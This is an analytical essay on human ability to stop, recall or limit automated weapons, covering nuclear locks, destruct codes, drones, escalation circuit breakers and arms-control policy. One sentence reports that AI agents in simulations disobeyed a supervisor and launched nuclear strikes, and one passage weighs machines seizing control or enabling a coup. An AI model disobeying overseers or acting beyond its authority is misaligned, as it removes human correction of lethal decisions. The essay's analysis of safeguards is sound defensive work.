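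For the fastest weapons, such as close-in guns, people have to complete their review before they switch on the automatic mode. Analysts can also check the entries in a target database months before a strike. AI may be useful in this slower work. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how crises escalate, and staff could check the results over weeks. Lin also recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight. Software could, for example, flag any target that depends on a single old report.

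Militaries could test their reviewing officers by planting known machine errors in exercises and counting how many the officers catch. The errors would have to be plausible and rare, because officers who expected one in every exercise would check more carefully than they do on an ordinary shift.

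## Technical means of stopping, recalling or limiting a weapon

An officer who spots a mistake still needs a way to stop the weapon. A device that can do this may also stop a weapon its owner wants to use, so designers have to weigh one failure against the other. Americans who work on nuclear weapons call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook on the weapons. Under the rule, a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise.

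### Locks and two-person rules

A permissive action link is an electronic lock that keeps people from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until they enter the right code. The United States first ordered the installation of these locks in June 1962. According to Bellovin (2004), they guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or coerced American troops, and allies, who were the original concern.

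American missile and bomber crews also need the code that comes with a presidential order. Warheads contain switches called stronglinks. Each unlocks only when it receives one complex pattern of electrical pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Designers may not store one of these patterns in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. Near the stronglink is a weaklink, a part that the warhead needs to detonate. The weaklink fails early in a fire or crash, so a bad enough accident disables the warhead before it can break the stronglink.

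The people who operate the locks can undo much of this protection. Blair (2015), who had served in a launch crew, wrote that until 1977 the code for unlocking US Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The checklist told crews to make sure that the panel already showed this code, so they did not have to wait for anyone to send it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. Blair replied by quoting a 1973 Air Force manual that gave eight zeros as the normal setting, and an official history that described removing the code from the launch centres. Those documents make his account much more convincing than the Air Force's denial.

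Strategic Air Command made the change to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each working more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. This weakened the two-person rule, which requires at least two qualified people, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other, to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. A code from outside compensated for having only one crew member awake. According to Blair, crews had already been napping for years.

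Blair also describes a much cruder way to stop a missile. The 1962 crew manual warned that after one kind of alarm, a single further fault could start a launch countdown. Recalibrating the missile would keep it from launching for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, a security team would park a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. Blair says teams did this a number of times during the Cold War.

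Problems like these are a good reason to inspect safeguards regularly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that take AI into account.

None of these safeguards can stop a valid order that a president gives because of a false warning. Locks are also harder to apply to weapons that troops use every day. A president can withhold a nuclear code from the crews for decades because nobody needs it, but a unit that launches hundreds of drones a week would need to hold the codes itself, much as the Minuteman crews did.

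### Bombers that turn back unless told to go on

In the late 1950s the Air Force wanted to get its bombers into the air at the first warning without committing them to an attack. It developed a procedure called Fail Safe, described in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Crews would fly to a set point on the route and turn for home unless they received a "go" message. According to Time, they could not arm their bombs before passing that point.

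Fail Safe differs from recalling bombers by radio because crews turn back unless they receive a message to go on. In tests, the Air Force got the message through to 95% of the aircraft. If 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and crews attack unless recalled, that rate means five will attack by mistake. Under Fail Safe, nobody sends the message and all 100 return. In a real war, however, five bombers that should have gone on will turn back.

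Fail Safe can still go wrong if someone sends the message by mistake or an enemy imitates it. Keeping armed bombers in the air is also dangerous. The National Security Archive describes a three-month trial in 1958 that kept nuclear-armed B-52s flying continuously on a route from Maine over Canada and Greenland. In 1968, a bomber with four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the area with plutonium. The United States then kept its armed bombers on runways, and in 1991 it took them off high alert.

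The same default would suit a drone that can circle for an hour while its operator checks the target, but not a ballistic missile, which can't pause in flight.

### Destroying a missile in flight

*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposed giving deployed nuclear missiles the kind of destruct device that test missiles already carry. Frankel, a physicist, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or disarm a missile launched by accident, but he could find no official study of how to do so. Former Senator Sam Nunn also backed the idea, and Cole (2001) reports that he thought it cheaper and more effective than missile defence.

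Frankel's system would work as follows:

1. Sensors near the silos and satellites overhead detect the launch and report it to a control centre.
2. Someone with the authority to order a launch decides whether this one was a mistake.
3. The centre sends a destruct code to the missile through satellites.
4. The missile or its warheads blow up, preferably high above the Earth.
5. The owner tells the target country where and when to watch for the explosion.

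The radio equipment would be ordinary. Frankel calculated that a transmitter on a satellite 36,000 kilometres up would need no more than about 12 watts. It would be harder to convince the country under threat that the warhead had been disabled. Only disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but radar would still show it approaching. A conventional explosion would be visible, but a dishonest owner could fake one and leave the warhead intact. Frankel therefore also considered setting off the warhead in space at very low power, which would produce X-rays that other countries' satellites could detect.

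Such a system could greatly lengthen the time available to correct a mistaken launch. On Blair's 2019 timetable, a false alarm would become clear at about 30 minutes, when nothing exploded, and the president would then have about 20 minutes to destroy the American missiles before they arrived. But Russia's sensors would have detected the missiles soon after launch, and Russian leaders would have to wait for them to self-destruct, trusting the government that had just launched them.

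An enemy would have almost no chance of triggering the devices by guessing the code, though militaries usually object that an enemy might trigger them. Frankel proposed a random string of 32 zeros and ones, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities, and a receiver that accepts only a limited number of attempts. With 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of stopping a given missile. With 100 attempts on each of 1,000 missiles, the chance of stopping any of them would be about one in 43,000.

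An enemy might also intercept a new code on its way from the missile field to the control centre. Frankel's protection was to combine the code with a second random string, called the key, that only the two ends have. The sender compares the two strings and writes 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ. With a short code of 011010 and a key of 110110, the sender transmits 010011. The receiver applies the same rule to 010011 and the key to recover 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, as long as nobody uses the key twice.

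Theft of the destruct codes is the more serious threat. Frankel suggested storing them in separate places, or splitting each one among several centres, which would have to combine their pieces to use it. He also proposed a disable code that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver once leaders had irrevocably decided on war, making a stolen destruct code useless.

The disable code works well for a deliberate attack, but not for launch on warning. Frankel would keep the destruct receiver working in that case, because the president might still discover that the warning was false. But if the warning was true, the enemy would have just attacked and would have a strong motive to use stolen codes. Launch on warning is therefore when the receiver would be most useful and also most exposed to misuse. A president who believed the missiles could be stopped might also launch more readily,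 though Frankel thought it unrealistic that a leader would deliberately gamble in this way.

Retired submarine commanders had doubts too. They told Frankel that they strongly opposed coded locks, which their missiles did not have at the time, and that destruct devices made them very uncomfortable. They mainly worried that extra parts would make the weapons less reliable. When pressed, they somewhat preferred the destruct device, because it would leave them free to fire.

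### Weapons that become harmless by themselves

A destruct signal works only if the weapon can receive it. Sea mines posed this problem more than a century ago. They could drift into shipping lanes and go on exploding after a war had ended. The Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed. Countries without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible.

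Amended Protocol II, a later United Nations agreement on landmines revised in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10% of mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup can fail in 1% of mines and still meet this standard, provided that the two kinds of failure are independent, since 10% of 1% is one in 1,000. A mine with a dead battery still contains explosives, so people clearing a field have to treat it as live.

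Designers can limit an autonomous weapon in a similar way, by fixing how long it may search, where it may go and what it may attack. Suppose a drone searches two square kilometres a minute, every ten square kilometres contain one civilian object that resembles its target, and its software mistakes 5% of such objects for the target. In a 30-minute search, the drone would pass six of these objects and have about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake. With a five-minute limit, it would pass one object and have a 5% chance of a mistake.

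A time limit is the most dependable of these limits, because it needs only a working clock. A limit on area fails if the drone can't determine its position, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation signals. A limit on target type relies on the same recognition software that may be making the mistake. All of these limits also depend on what the owner chooses to allow.

### Drones that jamming cannot stop

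A drone with a radio needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. The rule determines both how well the drone resists jamming and whether its owner can recall it.

| What the drone does without contact | Effect of enemy jamming | Chance of correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Returns home or lands | Stops the attack | Good: losing contact also ends a mistaken attack |
| Circles and waits | Delays the attack until the battery runs low | Fair: a recall order can arrive if contact returns |
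| Continues to the target | Very little | None until contact returns |

Heavy jamming makes drones that can continue without an operator more attractive. Once designers expect a drone to work without a radio, they can leave the radio out, which saves weight and gives the enemy no signal to detect. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where no human safeguard can work. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, for example, reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain because Ukraine so often jams satellite navigation.

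On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone without an operator. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, Ukrainian investigators believe that someone programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where its software picked the final target. If they are right, Semafor's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), slightly overstates the machine's part. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that developers had reportedly trained the drone to recognise propane tanks, and that it failed to get round a nearby building.

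The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but several findings support one another. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the approximately six drones in the group was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, images of the terrain, and code showing what kinds of objects the software would attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

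The missing antennas are the most important evidence on recall, because a drone with no antenna can't receive an order to stop. Radio silence alone would not show that a drone was beyond recall, since it could listen without transmitting. A drone without an antenna is committed at launch. If its operator noticed an error in the coordinates two minutes into a 20-minute flight, they could not use the remaining 18 minutes to correct it, as they could with a working radio.

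Engineers could add a receiver that only listens for a stop code, as in Frankel's design. Jamming might block the code, but it would not stop the attack. Capture is a bigger risk. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and Ukrainian experts could read the unencrypted computer. If every drone used the same stop code, one intact wreck would let Ukraine stop all the others. Each drone would therefore need its own code, and the military would have to keep track of thousands of codes. Many commanders would probably think this not worth the trouble for a cheap weapon that the military expects to lose on every flight.

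Limits on area and target type would not have prevented these deaths. If the investigators are right, the drone had both limits, and those limits directed it to fuel tanks at a gas station in a city.

### A circuit breaker for two sides

Stopping a single weapon doesn't help much when two automated systems are provoking each other. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an American army officer and two colleagues propose a military version of the stock market's circuit breakers. Countries would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If this measure rose too fast, automated weapons and decision systems on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

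Two countries, A and B, could each have a cyber defence program that automatically answers an attack by hitting twice as many servers as its country has just lost. If A's program wrongly attacks one server in B and each reply takes five seconds, B hits two servers, A hits four, and so on. After a minute the two programs have hit 8,191 servers, 2,730 of them in A.

Now give A's program a circuit breaker with three settings:

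- **Trigger:** the next counterattack would hit more than 50 servers.
- **Pause:** the program makes no attacks for 15 minutes, but continues to block intrusions and record what happens.
- **Default:** if no officer gives new orders by the end of the pause, the program stays on defence.

The breaker trips after 30 seconds, when A's program would otherwise hit 64 servers. By then the two sides have hit 63 servers between them, 42 of them in A. The default matters if the officers are asleep or still arguing after 15 minutes, because a program that resumed by itself would start again with a 64-server attack.

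If only A pauses, the result depends on how B wrote its software. If B's program only responds to attacks, the exchange ends. If it instead repeats its last attack, on 32 servers, every ten seconds until someone in B tells it to stop, it will make 90 attacks on 2,880 servers in 15 minutes. A would then lose slightly more servers than in a minute of unchecked escalation. If A's defences block 95% of these attacks, it loses only 144 more servers, which is a good reason to pause the attacks and leave the defences on. The pause also gives A's officials 15 minutes to call B, which they could not have done in 30 seconds.

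B could also exploit the rule. If it knew the threshold, it could hit 26 of A's servers just before an invasion, so that A's planned reply of 52 would trip the breaker and switch off A's counterattacks. Or B could hit 25 at a time to avoid tripping the breaker. A could keep the threshold secret, but a joint breaker works only if both sides know what will trip it. The proposal acknowledges that pauses might favour an aggressor, and suggests measuring subtler forms of attack and letting defenders respond in proportion. That would help, but software that classifies actions as defensive could make the same mistakes the breaker is supposed to stop.

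No central authority can halt both sides at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading, so each side would have to trust the other to stop. Missiles already in the air when a pause begins make that trust harder, because they will still land and the other side may take them for a violation. A workable pause would need to allow for the longest flight time of any weapon already launched.

### Who can stop the person at the top

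A circuit breaker relies on each government controlling its own machines and wanting to avoid a disaster. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, considers what might happen if a hacker took control, the AI went wrong, or a leader used the machines to seize power. In today's armies, a soldier can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Many people would have to cooperate before a disastrous order could take effect.

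Automation gradually removes the people who could refuse an order. The U.S. Air Force is developing drones that fly with a crewed fighter and obey its pilot, replacing human pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone could then take a broad order, such as suppressing the air defences in one area, and divide the work among the others. If machines replaced people at each higher level of command as well, one person might eventually command a force in which nobody else could refuse. Torges expects militaries to move in this direction because such forces would be cheaper and more capable.

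Torges takes three safeguards from nuclear command. The table adds the closest American nuclear precedent and the main weakness of each.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Nuclear precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated orders | Machines obey only orders with a valid cryptographic signature | Coded launch orders | A mistaken order can be genuine |
| Containment | Each controller can reach only part of the force, and the parts do not share one flaw | Separate crews and weapon systems | Identical software may fail everywhere |
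| Checks on orders from the top | Several parties must agree to commit the force, or lower levels can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Very limited: the president alone can order nuclear use | The commander may never accept it |

Containment makes a total loss much less likely, though it doesn't lower the average loss. Suppose a hacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any given controller. If one controller runs the whole force, the country has a 1% chance each year of losing all of it. If ten controllers each run a tenth, and their weaknesses are independent, the chance of losing at least one rises to nearly 10%, but the chance of losing half the force or more falls to about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same software, a single flaw could let a hacker take over all of them, and the chance of losing the whole force might be close to 1% again.

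Torges thinks commanders have good reason to adopt authenticated orders and containment, because both protect the commanders' control. This is probably too optimistic about containment, because ten different programs cost more than one and work together less smoothly. A military that values speed may buy one program for everything.

Checks on orders from the top are harder to introduce, because they limit the commander, who usually has to agree to them. A leader planning a coup would object, but an honest commander could too, because a second approver takes time to reach and an enemy might kill that person or block the call. Commanders may also fear machines that can refuse orders, since in simulations some AI agents have disobeyed a supervisor and launched nuclear strikes.

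False refusals would happen daily. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and a program refuses 90% of illegal orders but also 1% of legal ones. It would block about 110 legal orders for every illegal one it stopped, and troops under fire would soon find a way to switch it off. A check that applied only to rare, major decisions, such as sending a large part of the force into action or using it inside the country, would interfere much less often. A second person could then make the check instead of a program, but leaders are least willing to share control over these decisions.

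## Laws, policies and agreements on keeping the power to halt

Commanders and leaders who dislike limits on their authority will probably accept them only when a law, a superior or an agreement with a rival requires it. Governments have made many promises about human responsibility for weapons, but few of these promises require anyone to keep a working way to stop a weapon. Without one, the person responsible can only be held accountable after the damage is done.

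### The duty to call off an attack

The clearest legal duty to stop an attack is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

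More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regards the duty as customary law that binds every side in a conflict. Its version of the rule requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel the attack, which allows for cases where it cannot.

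Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to call off an attack, if they can, when they learn that the target is protected. A bomber crew who learn by radio that their target is a hospital must turn back, but someone who learns the same thing about a missile in flight may have no way to stop it. The article doesn't expressly require states to build weapons that they can recall. It does require attackers to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, so a lawyer could argue that a military shouldn't send a drone that can't receive a stop order when it has one that can. That argument is reasonable but far from settled.

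Autonomy also makes mistakes harder to notice. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. If the weapon selects a school, an operator who is unaware of this won't know to cancel the attack.

Article 57 offers little protection against escalation. Suppose a false alarm leads a country to attack a rival's radar station in the desert. The station is a military target and no civilians are nearby, so Article 57 does not require anyone to cancel the attack, even though it could start a war. The United Nations Charter forbids unprovoked attacks, but it has no rule about what an officer must do when one is under way.

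### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also has more concrete rules about stopping:

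- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from its operator before going on.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has selected, may not select new ones by itself if it loses contact.

These rules require a real ability to stop, but they have large gaps. A weapon that hits the wrong building still satisfies the first rule if it does so within the right time and area. The directive excludes mines and cyber weapons, although Scharre thinks a flash war is most plausible in cyberspace. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive binds only the department,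 whose leaders can rewrite it.

The Pentagon has since signalled that it wants to automate more of its targeting. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV and based on a review of the document. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, but foresees systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", leaving people on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

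The doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas. It warns against relying on AI without human oversight and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true now, since the passage about AI starting actions refers to the future.

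On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires their AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit for that action, so an agency could arguably satisfy it by repairing the software after a mistaken attack.

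Under the memorandum, agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, an AI company whose tools it used in the war with Iran, because Anthropic insisted that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The rule makes military sense because an enemy who broke into a supplier's network could otherwise switch off American weapons. But it also prevents the supplier from halting a failing system, so the military's own means of stopping it have to work.

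Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego's office published a letter warning that a rushed revision could shorten testing and reduce human judgment. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. There was no public sign of a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version still appears to apply.

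A new version of the directive could also cover targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system, as a drone does. The directive's rules on testing and stopping would then apply earlier, when an outdated database entry or a misread signal first causes the software to select a wrong target.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

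In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appears in each government's account of the meeting. It isn't a treaty, it sets up no inspections, and neither government defined human control.

In 2022, Britain, France and the United States told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This promise is broader than the Lima statement because informing a decision includes the warning that reaches the leader, which the Lima statement doesn't mention. India's position is closer to the Lima statement. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) reports that India told the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that human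 judgment must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

Guidance that accompanied the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024 barred US agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or terminate nuclear use. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded both the earlier memorandum and its guidance. Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though a planned classified annex might. The memorandum could not repeal the human-in-the-loop policy that Congress wrote into the 2025 defence act.

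On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all the nuclear weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

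Three of the governments that opposed the resolution had promised much the same thing themselves in 2022, so their opposition doesn't mean they want machines to launch missiles. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of the resolution, begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence seldom vote for such a statement. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also attributes the resolution's limited effect to the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

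The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), but there seems to be no public report of a second vote. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that in early December 2026, 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep full human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

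### What "human control" leaves undefined

A government could keep the Lima promise in very different ways. In one country, the president studies separate radar and satellite reports for an hour, then decides. In another, the president has 30 seconds to approve a machine's summary. In a third, the president approves a set of responses in peacetime and an AI chooses among them during an attack, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The third government could say that a human had made the decision in advance. Even Perimeter, as Thompson describes it, would satisfy the promise, because a person in the bunker has to press the button.

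Official terms for conventional weapons are just as vague. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares several of them. The American directive refers to "appropriate levels" of judgment, Britain to "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO to clear human responsibility. None of these phrases sets a minimum time for review or requires the reviewer to have information that did not come through the machine, though review does little good without both enough time and such information.

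The promise also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the decision to stop. A president who orders a launch has exercised human control at that moment. If the warning that prompted the order turns out to be false five minutes later, the promise does not require that a cancelling order be able to reach the crews.

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) proposes agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A useful agreement could specify that no leader receives an attack warning based only on AI output, that a named officer can hold back an order until a second type of sensor confirms the attack, and that crews regularly practise receiving a cancellation. These terms are far more specific than "human control", and a government that accepted any of them would have to change how its forces work.

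### Fail-safe reviews

A government can check its own nuclear forces for weaknesses without anyone else's agreement. In a fail-safe review, experts with access to secret systems look for ways an accident, a hacker, a false warning or a disobedient officer could lead to nuclear use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Later that decade, the Navy gave its missile submarines coded locks. Retired submarine commanders had told Frankel they opposed such locks. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for 2022.

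Such a review could make it easier to stop a launch. On Blair's timetable, a president has about half a minute to decide to cancel a launch order, because the cancellation takes about four minutes to prepare, send and check. If staff prepared it in advance and crews could verify it within a minute of the president's decision, the president would have three and a half minutes to decide, without slowing the launch itself. But a cancellation that is quick to verify may also be easier to fake, so the reviewers would have to test it against an enemy who wanted to stop a real order.

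The weakness of these reviews is that each government assesses its own work. Reviewers may find a problem that nobody fixes, and the public may never hear of it. Their instructions may also exclude the policy that creates the time pressure, so a review can make launch on warning less accident-prone while leaving it in place.

### Ending launch on warning

Blair and others have long wanted nuclear states to give up launch on warning. A president could announce that the country will not launch until warheads have landed, and remove the option from war plans and training. That would protect the time to correct a false alarm only as long as the president kept to it. A more lasting method is to make the missiles physically slower to launch. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and crews fitted the silos with safety devices that somebody would have to remove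 by hand. If all land-based missiles were kept this way, a false alarm would be over long before anyone could act on it.

Defenders of prompt launch object that waiting could let an enemy destroy the missiles in their silos. How much this weakens deterrence depends on what else the country has. Suppose a country has 400 warheads in silos and 400 on submarines at sea, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the silos. If the president waits, 440 warheads survive, which is probably enough to deter anyone. A country with the same silos but only 20 warheads at sea would have 60 left, and its leaders would find the objection much more convincing. A joint agreement is difficult partly because the same rule would weaken some countries' deterrence much more than others'.

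Critics also warn that in a crisis, each side might race to put its missiles back on alert for fear that the other had started first. Suppose two countries each have 400 missiles in silos and can make 100 ready per day. If one country gets a day's lead and its missiles carry one warhead each, it can attack at most 100 of the other's silos. With ten warheads per missile, it has 1,000 and can attack all 400. Limits on warheads per missile would therefore make it safer to take missiles off alert, as would having submarines that the race doesn't affect.

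Given this objection, a country that depends on silos has good reason to improve its other forces before it gives up launch on warning. The objection is a weaker reason for a country with many submarines at sea to keep launch on warning, since that country risks a mistaken launch mainly to save missiles it may not need.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days in all to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

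The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have required that operators can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. It also called for limits on the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. It would have barred the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a human.

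The words "and/or" weaken the rule. A drone with no radio could comply by destroying itself after an hour, even though its operator could not stop it before then. The draft also didn't define "timely," which could mean anything from a second for a close-in gun to an hour for a slow drone.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. That day Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging governments to keep the reference in the chair's paper to deactivating or neutralising weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair's summary of the result mentions human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not deactivation. Austria complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs removed at the last minute, without naming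 them. It is therefore unclear whether the rule on deactivation survived.

Governments also disagree about what they accepted. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the experts that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. If both readings stand, a government could accept the whole text without changing any of its weapons.

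Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Seventy of them belonged to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. But the convention works by consensus, so one member can block a decision that all the others support.

The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ended early on November 21. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop". The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether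 it should be binding. A News quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying a binding treaty is still possible. The ICRC regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

One argument for adopting binding rules soon is that autonomous weapons may otherwise become too established to change. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that they will become entrenched in military practice while governments talk. This is especially likely for weapons built without a way to stop them, because a military that has bought 100,000 drones without receivers for a stop command won't want to replace them. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law differently. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable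 autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

Russia replies that existing law applies in full, and that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm. The United States objects more broadly to international control. In debate over a separate 2025 resolution on military AI, its delegation warned against "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly still adopted that resolution, which led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the talks as the first such gathering under the UN.

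Autonomous weapons may well reduce harm in some cases, but that is not a reason to leave out a way to stop them. Existing law is also weakest here, since Article 57 requires people to cancel an attack but does not clearly require a weapon that lets them. A better objection to a new treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons may not join. Supporters could write one outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five European countries worried about Russia have since left.

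### Calling the other side

Treaties work slowly, and the outcome of a crisis may depend on governments talking quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages, which were less likely to be misunderstood than a telephone call. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required warships to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid mock attacks on each other. Although neither agreement stops a weapon, both give a government a way to show that it acted by mistake.

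In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, to cover encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft. A captain who sees a drone turn sharply towards the ship can't tell whether somebody ordered the turn, the software chose it or something broke. Common rules could set a minimum distance and a signal that makes a machine back away. Governments could also agree to ask for an explanation before they retaliate for a machine's action. An aggressor might disguise a deliberate attack as a malfunction, so asking first would be safest when nobody had died.

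A hotline also helps only if both governments are willing to use it. India and Pakistan had military hotlines in March 2022, when an Indian missile accidentally flew into Pakistan, but Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American secretary of defense. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A permanent channel for AI incidents would need technical staff on both ends who could say which system had failed and whether it was still running.

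Reaching an official with authority on the other side by hotline might take ten minutes. That is quick enough when ships have collided, or when missiles will take half an hour to land. Automated cyberattacks could escalate faster than that, so a hotline helps only if a circuit breaker has already paused the fighting.

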